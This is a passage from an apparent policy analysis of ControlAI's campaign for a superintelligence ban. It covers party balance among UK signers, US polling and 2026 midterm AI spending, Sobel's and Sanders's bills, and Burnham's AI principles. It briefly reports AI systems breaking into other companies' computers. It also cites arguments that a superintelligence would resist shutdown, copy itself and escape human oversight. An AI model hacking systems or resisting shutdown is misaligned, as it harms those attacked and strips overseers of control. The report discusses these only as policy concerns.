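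ControlAI could run the missing experiment itself. It could show four groups of Conservative voters the UK statement with no names, five Labour names, five Conservative names or five names from different parties, and ask whether they agree with it. With 750 voters in each group, a difference of more than about five percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the Labour names made no difference, the campaign could recruit lawmakers without regard to party.

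### Which parties the MPs on the list come from

ControlAI describes its supporters as cross-party. Its May 2026 list included 44 MPs. The table gives their parties at the 2024 general election, with each party's share of the 650 seats.

| Party | Seats won in 2024 | MPs who signed | Share of seats | Share of MP signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 63.2% | 56.8% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 18.6% | 6.8% |
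| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Alliance and SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Others | 21 | 0 | 3.2% | 0% |

Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 has signed, as has more than half of the SNP group. Labour's share of signatories is slightly below its share of seats, which is unsurprising because its ministers can hardly sign a demand on their own government. If Conservatives had signed in proportion to their seats, about eight would have signed. The probability of three or fewer signing by chance is about one in 40.

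The list is cross-party but leans left, probably further than the table suggests, because several of the Labour signers, such as John McDonnell and Nadia Whittome, are on the left of their party. A hostile newspaper could easily portray the MPs on the list as backing a left-wing cause, since only three of them are Conservatives.

The low number of Conservative signatories may have causes other than partisanship. A shrunken opposition party has to use many of its MPs as spokespeople, who can't freely sign public statements. This would also help explain why only one Liberal Democrat has signed. ControlAI may also have briefed few Conservatives. It hasn't published the number of briefings by party, so it is unclear whether Conservatives refused to sign or never had a meeting.

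In the House of Lords, by contrast, more than a dozen Conservative peers have signed, including the former ministers Earl Howe and Lord Robathan. Conservative politicians evidently can accept the argument. But peers don't need voters to elect them or a local party to select them, so they are freer to ignore a backlash.

The three Conservative MPs may also have disproportionate influence. Sir John Whittingdale is a former culture secretary, and Bob Blackman became chair of the 1922 Committee, which represents Conservative backbenchers, in 2024. If lawmakers follow colleagues they respect, Blackman's support could help the campaign more than that of the next ten Labour MPs to sign.

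lgonza gives the Conservative Environment Network as a warning about relying on one party. Its caucus peaked at more than 130 MPs, about 37% of the party in the Commons, and fell to 49 after the 2024 election. Because the party itself had shrunk to 121 MPs, 49 was still about 40% of it. The network had kept its appeal to Conservatives and lost most of its members anyway, simply because they lost their seats. With 25 of its 44 MPs from Labour, ControlAI could lose much of its Commons list in the same way at the next election.

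### American voters and their representatives

American voters disagree about AI much less than their politicians do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, about two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

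Several polls allow a closer comparison. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports a poll on whether AI will threaten humanity's future. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* and the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* report polling by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington organisation that favours stronger regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked workers whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

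| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI industry needs regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 | Tech.co |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 | Cobb County Courier |
| Government should formally review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Star-Telegram |
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI | 50% | 32% | 18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

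These polls asked different people at different times, so small differences between the party gaps mean little, but the threat to humanity divides the parties less than jobs do. This is one reason to campaign only on extinction, although that theme moved people to act less than any other in the British trial.

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. If one party proposed a ban and the other proposed strict standards, the party proposing standards would probably win more support, whereas a campaign for a ban does better when the alternative is no regulation.

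Voters already show some signs of division. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), published by the Pew Research Center in November 2025, reported that the parties still differed over regulation. Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats viewed them much less favourably and Republicans more favourably, according to The Washington Times (2026).

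#### Members of Congress

Congress is already split by party on AI regulation. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* concludes that most Democrats want more guardrails and most Republicans want a hands-off approach. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* scores politicians in the 2026 midterms from −100 for the most regulation to +100 for the least. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34, with slight overlap.

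But these scores cover AI regulation as a whole, and a Republican who dislikes rules on biased hiring software may still fear a system that nobody can control. The Republican Party is also divided between populists and allies of Silicon Valley. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposal to restrict the states' power to regulate AI (Tech Brew, 2025).

Some Republicans went further in September 2026, after AI systems broke into other companies' computers. Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about "AI models going rogue" and called the company's conduct of one test "reckless", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Two other Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, who promised "commonsense guardrails". People who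 knew about the talks told Semafor that they were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

A warning about extinction seems to have brought senators from both parties together, which is good news for ControlAI's approach. But they were discussing guardrails, and the senator planning a bill to ban superintelligence was Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of Congress. Sanders organised a briefing for both parties, at which Hinton was to speak. Still, if most Republicans first hear of a ban as Sanders's idea, the next Republican who wants to support it will have to explain why they agree with him.

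Democrats also have an electoral reason to make AI their own issue. Bill Foster of Illinois, who wanted a special House committee on AI, said that "we can't repeat Republicans' mistake of letting Congress sit on the sidelines". He may well be right about Republicans, but those who hear him learn that Democrats are claiming the issue.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Groups with a stake in AI policy spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on an American election as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, divides the spending into $27.9 million from an industry-backed network that opposes most regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more of it. The main ones were:

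| Group | Funders | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | A single federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit); Anthropic staff | Binding rules for the leading AI companies, with support in both parties | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
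| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make money from the AI industry a liability, and make Democrats the party that opposes it | All the candidates they targeted lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. The safety side outspent the industry's side, which few people would have predicted a year earlier, but much of the safety money came from Anthropic, itself an AI company. Someone who distrusts the whole industry could see the election as a contest between two AI companies over which rules would suit them.

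Public First deliberately backed both Democrats and Republicans, but of the five Republicans Gage names, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The new Congress therefore has fewer Republicans with a reason to be grateful to safety campaigners than the group spent money to elect, which should worry anyone who wants support from both parties.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance wanted to make the issue partisan. Gage credits them with 11 defeats out of 11, but the count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans. Republican politicians might conclude that being seen as friendly to AI companies is dangerous, or that campaigns about AI are one more way for Democrats to attack them. ControlAI needs them to reach the first conclusion, but it doesn't control the groups that ran the adverts.

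#### How much AI affected the vote

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes part of the Democrats' success to anxiety about AI. But Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

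Hashim's view is easier to believe, because a voter can sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote for her usual party. Gage also warns that it is hard to tell what the money achieved, since most of the defeated candidates were Republicans in a year when more than 40 House seats swung against their party.

Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence, because voters were deciding only that question. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. These votes were about land, water and electricity, though, not superintelligence. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties also campaigned on AI, but the themes it lists are job losses, utility bills and children's safety, not extinction.

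#### The votes a ban would need

Hashim expects Congress to pass strong AI legislation in early 2027, perhaps including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He says Democrats with such large majorities have less need to compromise, which is true for an ordinary bill. WilmerHale gives them at least 256 of 435 House seats and 55 of 100 Senate seats, so they would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require.

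A ban would need more support than that. President Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto with two thirds of each chamber, which on these figures would take 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. ControlAI's plan ends in a treaty, which two thirds of the Senate would also have to approve. The plan therefore can't succeed in the United States without Republican support, however many seats Democrats win.

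Those 12 senators may become harder to find over the next two years. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to investigate how the Trump administration has handled AI, and possibly the companies' donations to the White House ballroom. Both are worth investigating, but if Republicans mainly see AI oversight used against their own president, some will start to oppose it.

In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons can pass a law without the opposition, so backlash would do less harm at first. It would do more harm later, because a ban on superintelligence has to last as long as anybody is able to build it, and any future majority could repeal it.

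### Whether the obstacle is ignorance or interests

Miotti and colleagues think a fight between parties is avoidable. They argue that most political campaigns take from some people and give to others, whereas extinction would kill everyone, whatever their wealth or party. Only an extreme minority, in their view, would knowingly gamble with human survival to get superintelligence. Opponents would therefore find it hard to divide or confuse people, and a campaign could win with much less money than one over abortion or drug laws. They expect the same to be true between countries. On this view, the obstacle is that people don't know about the risk, so campaigners need to tell them.

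A critic who replied to their plan online thinks it gets politics wrong. Elon Musk and others who helped found OpenAI were worried about extinction, and they responded by building the thing they feared. Politicians want power, the critic argues, so a government that really believed in superintelligence would try to get it first, to strengthen its army and control its own people. In this view, the obstacle is a conflict of interests between elites and everybody else, so more briefings for elites would make the race worse, and only a mass movement strong enough to overrule them could stop it.

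ControlAI's side answered that the behaviour of AI company founders is a poor guide to how governments would act. It said Sam Altman was already starting companies and Dario Amodei was already doing AI research, so each carried on with his work. It also argued that in a democracy many people share a decision, which should favour caution if they all know about the danger. Another participant said politics had worked reasonably well for limiting atomic weapons, and somebody replied that it had also worked very well for creating them.

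#### Why informed people might still race

People can all want to survive and still have conflicting interests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody builds it, and a 90% chance that a rival builds it if one company stops. If the company continues and builds it, the risk is 10%. If the company stops, the risk is 90% of 10%, or 9%, and it gives up a fortune. An executive could accept everything in ControlAI's briefing and still continue, especially if she believes her company is more careful than its rivals.

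This supports the critic's claim that information isn't enough, but it also gives the same executive a reason to want a ban that binds everyone. If a treaty with inspections reduced q to 5% and she stopped, the risk would fall to 0.5%. The people who race today don't necessarily oppose a ban, although they may say they do while they expect it to fail.

Some people would still oppose a ban after hearing the whole argument. Those who put r at one in a thousand don't think they are gambling with human survival, and those dying of a disease that a superintelligence might cure could reasonably accept a larger risk than a healthy 30-year-old would. Investors in AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, which gives them a motive to believe that r is low. Miotti and colleagues are right that hardly anyone wants extinction, but many people could still fight a ban. The $27.9 million in the midterms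 came from people who must have heard about extinction risk many times.

The critic's remedy of treating politicians as the enemy would make the movement easy to identify with one side, and the movement would still need politicians to pass the law. Companies are also divided. In September 2026 OpenAI began lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements, and its chief of global affairs said the company wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse. At the same time, its president was one of the main funders of Leading the Future. OpenAI may want a law partly to ensure that it is mild, but its open acceptance of slower progress makes it harder to describe as simply an opponent.

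### Who gets to talk to ministers

In Britain, the companies' advantage is their access to government. lgonza reviewed published records of ministers' meetings and the register of consultant lobbyists for the 15 months from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The AI industry and its supporters had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI in that time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is in charge of AI policy, held 314, or about five a week.

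Industry participants outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 in that department's ministerial meetings on AI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind appeared 37 times, more than the 28 appearances by all non-industry participants combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister anywhere in government and none at the department. Twelve AI organisations also employed outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had three each.

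lgonza, whose community collaborates with ControlAI, attaches several caveats. ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, so the comparison with its record isn't like for like. The true total is higher than 530, because the disclosures leave out special advisers, informal contacts and companies' own government affairs staff. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job and doesn't prove that they have undue influence.

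The ratio of 8.7 to 1 may be normal, since a technology minister is bound to meet many technology companies, just as a farming minister meets many farmers. A comparison with another department would help show whether it is. Many of the meetings were presumably about investment or data centres rather than a ban. Even so, a minister who hears from companies every day and has never met ControlAI will probably find the companies' account of a ban's costs more vivid than any list of supportive backbenchers. If support in Parliament doesn't reach ministers, the campaign could gather signatures for years without much effect on the department that would write the law.

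### Keeping support in more than one party

The easiest way to correct the list's party imbalance is to recruit from underrepresented parties. If the next seven MPs to sign were all Conservatives, their share of the list would rise from 7% to about 20%, slightly above their share of seats. At the usual conversion rate, this would take about 15 briefings. Conservative backbenchers are the obvious people to ask, ideally with an introduction from Blackman or Swayne. The campaign should also talk to Reform UK, though some existing signatories may dislike being listed alongside its MPs.

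Turning away a willing Labour MP in the meantime makes no sense, but the campaign can choose when to publish names and which signers to put in front of journalists. If the signers agree to wait, it could hold five Labour signatures for a few weeks and announce them together with those of two Conservatives and a Liberal Democrat.

Some evidence suggests that joint announcements help. One theory predicts that voters will suspect a sell-out when the other side supports their party's proposal. Another predicts that they will take the unexpected support as a sign that the proposal is good. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024), a working paper, tested both with experiments in representative surveys and found support for the second. The effect presumably depends on surprise, so a joint announcement by a left-wing Labour MP and Sir Desmond Swayne should impress people more than one by two moderates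 who agree about most things.

García Martínez advises campaigners not to change their message to please anyone, because lawmakers compare notes and will stop trusting a campaigner whose story varies. In her meetings, a lawmaker's party mattered less than whether the lawmaker knew some computer science, had worked on a problem that needs international cooperation, or was senior. Before she started, she had expected meetings with different parties to feel very different.

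A campaigner can still open with different true points for different MPs, such as national security for one and the power of AI companies for another, as long as she would be happy for each to overhear the other's briefing. She should ask them all for the same thing. The UK statement has a small flaw here, since it calls for the country to keep a promise that only Labour made. ControlAI would have to rewrite that sentence if another party came to power.

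Staying out of elections is probably wise as well. Even a group that spends on candidates from both parties can end up with allies in only one, as Public First did, and adverts against a lawmaker make her colleagues less willing to meet the group that ran them. But lawmakers may take less notice of a group that can't reward or punish them.

A bill's lead sponsors matter most, so a campaign should try to find one from each main party before anyone introduces the bill, even if this delays it by a few months. Cross-party sponsorship seems feasible in Britain, since Alex Sobel's amendment on emergency powers over AI had co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

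### Early signs that support is becoming partisan

AI policy has already gone through this process once, in the American states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted responded, so the survey is less informative than the debates. They found broad support in both parties at first, even for some rules that might have been controversial, because neither party owned the subject yet. Agreement became harder later. Four things can set off the division, and each suggests something to watch for:

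- *How politicians define the problem.* Extinction belongs to neither party. Trouble is likely when speeches about superintelligence turn into speeches about billionaires, free speech or red tape, on which every lawmaker already has a side.
- *What they propose to do.* Legislators who agreed on mild measures fell out over stronger ones. ControlAI's requests get stronger by design, so it should expect less agreement on a ban than on the first statement.
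- *Who speaks for it.* Academics were acceptable to both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives could put one of them off. If a party starts inviting its own experts on extinction risk, and they disagree with the other party's experts, the campaign has a problem.
- *Where the issue ends up.* A bill that goes to a committee on consumer protection or labour law will probably inherit that committee's quarrels. One that goes to a defence or security committee may do better with conservatives.

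If voters divide by party, those who follow the news closely will probably do so first, as they did on climate change. Pollsters could ask voters every few months whether AI threatens humanity's future and report the party gap separately for this group. If that gap grew from 7 points to 20 while other voters stayed the same, the campaign would still have time to find new messengers. The campaign could also count the news stories about extinction risk that mention politicians from each party, roughly as Merkley and Stecula did for climate change.

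The list of signers is a less sensitive measure of backlash. Conservatives make up about 7% of the MPs on it, so even if nothing changed, there would be a one in four chance that none of the next 20 signers were Conservative. ControlAI would learn more from refusals. After every 20 briefings, it could record the share of briefed MPs from each party who signed, and it could ask those who declined whether they would have signed if more of their own colleagues had. If Conservatives who once signed at the same rate as other MPs began to decline and gave the other names on the list as their reason, the backlash would have started.

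## Moving from acknowledging the risk to asking for a ban

Even if equal numbers of lawmakers from every party backed the UK statement, they would only be asking for binding regulation, while ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. A lawmaker can agree with all of the statement and still think a ban is a bad idea. In 2026 the campaign's allies in Parliament began making stronger requests, which gives some evidence of how many lawmakers will go further.

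### What a lawmaker has to add

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and went on building more powerful AI. That may have been reckless, but it wasn't a contradiction. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a good case for a ban only if she also accepts something like these claims:

- Nobody will know how to build superintelligence safely by the time somebody is able to build it.
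- Governments can define superintelligence in a law and catch people who break it.
- A ban would work better than strict licensing.

If she gave each of the three claims a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%. She doesn't need to be sure of the claim about safety, since even a modest chance of building superintelligence unsafely could justify a ban. But a ban that nobody can enforce may achieve nothing, so her doubts about enforcement matter more.

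The claim about safety has the best support. According to Self's reporting, the AI Security Institute's leaders told Burnham in their November letter that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's methods of keeping AI safe will still be good enough once AI becomes much more powerful. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

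Whether a ban works better than licensing depends largely on how well inspectors can tell dangerous projects from safe ones. Suppose that countries with 90% of the world's AI development would join a licensing treaty, and that inspectors would recognise and stop 70% of the dangerous projects there. Licensing would then stop 63% of all dangerous projects. If countries with only 60% of AI development would join a ban, and it stopped every project there, it would stop 60% of dangerous projects, slightly fewer than licensing. But if inspectors could recognise only 20% of dangerous projects, licensing would stop just 18%, far fewer than the ban.

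So a lawmaker who accepts the claim about safety already accepts most of the argument against relying on licences. An honestly run licensing system would amount to a ban on superintelligence, as would a strict enough testing rule. A ban is also compatible with licences for less powerful systems, and ControlAI wants both.

### From a kill switch to a ban

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed New Clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. If all of them had also signed the campaign's statement, they would be between a fifth and a quarter of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed by May.

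Unlike a ban, an emergency power would let a company go on building superintelligence in Britain until something went wrong. A British minister also can't switch off a data centre in Texas. Sobel concedes the power's limits in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, where he argues that a superintelligence would resist shutdown and copy itself, in which case a minister who tried to shut it down might already be too late. He also encouraged the House of Lords to take NC12 forward in the autumn, so the Commons had evidently not adopted it.

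On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule. He told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as Pinsent Masons reported. He also said that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, which he presumably hoped Conservatives would recognise.

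ControlAI's draft bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Under the full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, courts could imprison a person for life and fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would also have to confiscate the AI model and usually order its destruction.

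The government turned the bill down on the day Sobel introduced it. It told reporters that a ban wasn't the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026). Many people who worry about superintelligence were also asking for narrower measures. At an event in Parliament the day before, Figueiredo (2026) heard speakers call for licences for advanced AI, new safeguards in the cybersecurity bill and a legal footing for the AI Security Institute.

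Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They were asking for something ministers had just refused, although most signatories had presumably agreed to sign before they knew that.

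| Request | Date in 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power to shut down data centres (NC12) | March | More than 10 MPs |
| Binding regulation (the UK statement) | Total on 5 May | 93 MPs and peers, 32 devolved lawmakers |
| A ban in Britain and an international agreement | 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers |

Support doesn't fall steadily as the requests get stronger, because some ways of showing support are easier and open to more people. Only MPs can sign an amendment in the Commons, while both MPs and peers can sign a letter, which takes little more than an email. The letter's request is much stronger than the statement's, but most signatories didn't have to do much more to support it. Signing was probably hardest for Labour MPs, since they were publicly asking their own prime minister to change his mind.

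MPs probably did not debate Sobel's bill on Friday 13 November, when it was due for its second reading, the first chance to debate and vote on a bill's principle. On the Fridays set aside for backbenchers' bills, MPs usually have time for only the first few on the list, and a single MP can block any of the others by shouting "object". No newspaper seems to have reported a debate on Sobel's bill that day. The announcement of Ben Lake's debate on 19 November also described it as the first in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would be wrong if MPs had debated the bill six days earlier.

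The bill almost certainly made no progress, and MPs didn't have to vote on it. A vote would have been the best evidence so far of how many MPs would support a ban against the government's wishes.

### How many earlier signers moved to the ban

It would be more useful to know how many of the letter's signatories had earlier signed the statement, but nobody seems to have published that number. Sobel and John McDonnell certainly signed the statement and also backed something stronger. McDonnell signed the letter, and Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined the coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians before he introduced his bill. Sobel had also backed ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes, so he has taken nearly all of the increasingly difficult steps that Alfour has in mind.

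Baroness Foster also signed the letter, but in January she had already urged the government to lead international efforts towards a prohibition. Her signature therefore doesn't show that anyone went from acknowledging the risk to asking for a ban between May and September. The same may be true of Lord Goldsmith, another signatory, who explained to peers in January how governments could monitor chips and data centres.

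At most about 75% of the 93 Westminster signers had gone on to support the ban, and the share is lower if the letter brought in new people. At the British and Canadian signing rates, about 52% of signers need to go on to support a ban to justify starting with a mild request. That would be about 48 people, or roughly two thirds of the names on the letter. If the Canadian figure counts the Bloc Québécois as a single signature, about 25 people would be enough.

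ControlAI published the letter, so someone could compare it with the list of signers in an afternoon. If the overlap is 60, the mild statement worked well as a first step. If it is 20, the letter mostly reached people who would have supported a ban anyway, and the campaign could have asked for one sooner.

Some prominent supporters have goals other than a ban. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign there in July. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her meant heavy investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. She may also favour a ban, but a government could do everything on that list without one. It could even use her call for investment as a reason to build more powerful AI in Britain.

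### What Burnham accepted

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He told them that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, with four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

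1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. He accepted a good deal of what ControlAI tells lawmakers, but he stopped well short of what it wants:

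| Claim or request | Burnham's position |
|---|---|
| AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | Accepted, in the institute's words, which include "highly uncertain" |
| AI that improves itself without people is getting closer | Accepted |
| Countries need an agreement soon | Accepted |
| Outside experts should check AI companies' work | Accepted, and he suggested they might work inside the companies |
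| Developers must prove they can control a system before building it | No such commitment |
| Governments should be able to stop a dangerous project | Supports being able to "step in", but announced no legal power |
| Governments should ban superintelligence | The government refused in September, and he announced no change |

Sunak mentioned extinction in 2023, but No 10's account of the session doesn't. However, Burnham described a problem that had come much closer in recent months, whereas Sunak played the danger down. Burnham also said it was not "all doom", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

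His government also announced its own amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend in March. It commits ministers to reviewing whether the bill's new rules should cover government services. It doesn't give them a power to shut down data centres, so the campaign still hadn't secured the more modest of Sobel's two proposals after eight months and a prime minister's warning.

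#### A step or a substitute

Burnham's main principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". A campaigner could argue that this principle rules out building a superintelligence by adding the premise that nobody knows how to control one. The AI Security Institute comes close to stating that premise in its letter, which Burnham asked the institute to publish.

But the people building superintelligence can endorse the same principle. In November, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026) calls this incoherent because it assumes that a company can build superintelligence and keep control of it. "Incoherent" is too strong, since Altman might be right that OpenAI can do both, but his statement shows how little the principle rules out. If a company can agree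 to it and carry on as before, getting a prime minister to agree to it isn't yet progress towards stopping the company.

So the principle is a step towards a ban if developers have to demonstrate control before they build a system. If they only have to promise control, it is a substitute for a ban. Burnham hasn't chosen between these requirements. At the session, Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, asked him whether the leading companies would accept his principles. Burnham replied that some people in the companies had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but they may have meant transparency rules rather than a ban.

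An MP could clarify Burnham's position by asking whether a company should be allowed to train a system it can't show it will control. If he said yes, MPs would know that his principle allows a company to build a system before finding out whether it can control it. Saying no would commit him to something close to a ban, at least until safety research improves. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, defends a conditional ban of this kind, which would last until developers can build superintelligence safely and with widespread public consent.

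There isn't much time to get an answer. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Once ministers have a compact to defend, they can tell anyone who wants a ban that countries have already agreed to keep humans in control. The Straits Times reports that the leaders' summit is in November 2027 and that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait that long to act.

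MPs who accept the danger but don't want to back Sobel could support the recommendations that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made in November. The committee called for targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention, but not a ban. Several of these proposals would help enforce a ban. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention, which gives ControlAI an obvious place to argue that the convention should include a ban.

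### A bill without a list

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 without first collecting a long list of colleagues who acknowledged extinction risk. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

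The American bill goes further than Sobel's. Besides a permanent ban on superintelligence, it would immediately pause work on any system that takes 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would last until a new federal department had its full staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

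People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares this penalty with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", as the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls it, which usually means a court dissolves the company.

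Sanders wanted the bill to start a conversation, whereas ControlAI prefers to have it before a bill is introduced. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him saying six weeks before the midterms, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now". A bill can start that conversation faster than briefings can, because journalists will cover a senator's proposal to jail AI executives more readily than another lawmaker's name on a list.

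Asking for a ban can also give the idea a party label faster. Semafor's headline attributed the ban to progressive Democrats, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented it as the work of leading progressives. The British letter, by contrast, had Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories.

By November Casar was asking for less. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He then called for a "skinny bill" against it that might attract Republican support. The Americans thus narrowed a sweeping demand, unlike the British campaign, which started with a mild one and strengthened it. Asking for a sweeping law first would help if it made the skinny bill look moderate, but the experiments on radical flanks give little reason to expect that.

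ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes an American ban on new data centres, partly because it would be unilateral disarmament, and recommends a global prohibition through agreements under which "no country leaves itself stranded". A ban on superintelligence in America alone seems open to the same objection if other countries keep developing it. Britain has less to lose by going first, since most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

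### Defining something nobody has built

Someone has to write down what a ban forbids, and the proposals so far define superintelligence in quite different ways:

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| NC12 | AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" |
| Sobel's bill, in ControlAI's draft | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
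| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that beats humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

A system could meet one of these definitions and not another. An AI that outperformed people at most office work but could not attack anyone would count under the American bill and probably not under the British ones. A very good hacking system might count under Sobel's bill even if it was useless at everything else. Burnham suspected that hackers had used AI tools in the November attack that forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline. A lawyer could argue that a system capable of carrying out such an attack on its own already gets around the government and damages national security.

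Another problem with definitions based on what a system can do to humanity or the state is that nobody can safely test for it. A regulator who waits to see whether an AI can defeat the armed forces will find out too late. Both bills therefore also restrict *precursors*, the abilities and kinds of research likely to lead to superintelligence. Regulators can measure many of these in advance, but the earlier the warning sign, the more likely existing AI already shows it.

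#### The objection that the American bill bans today's AI

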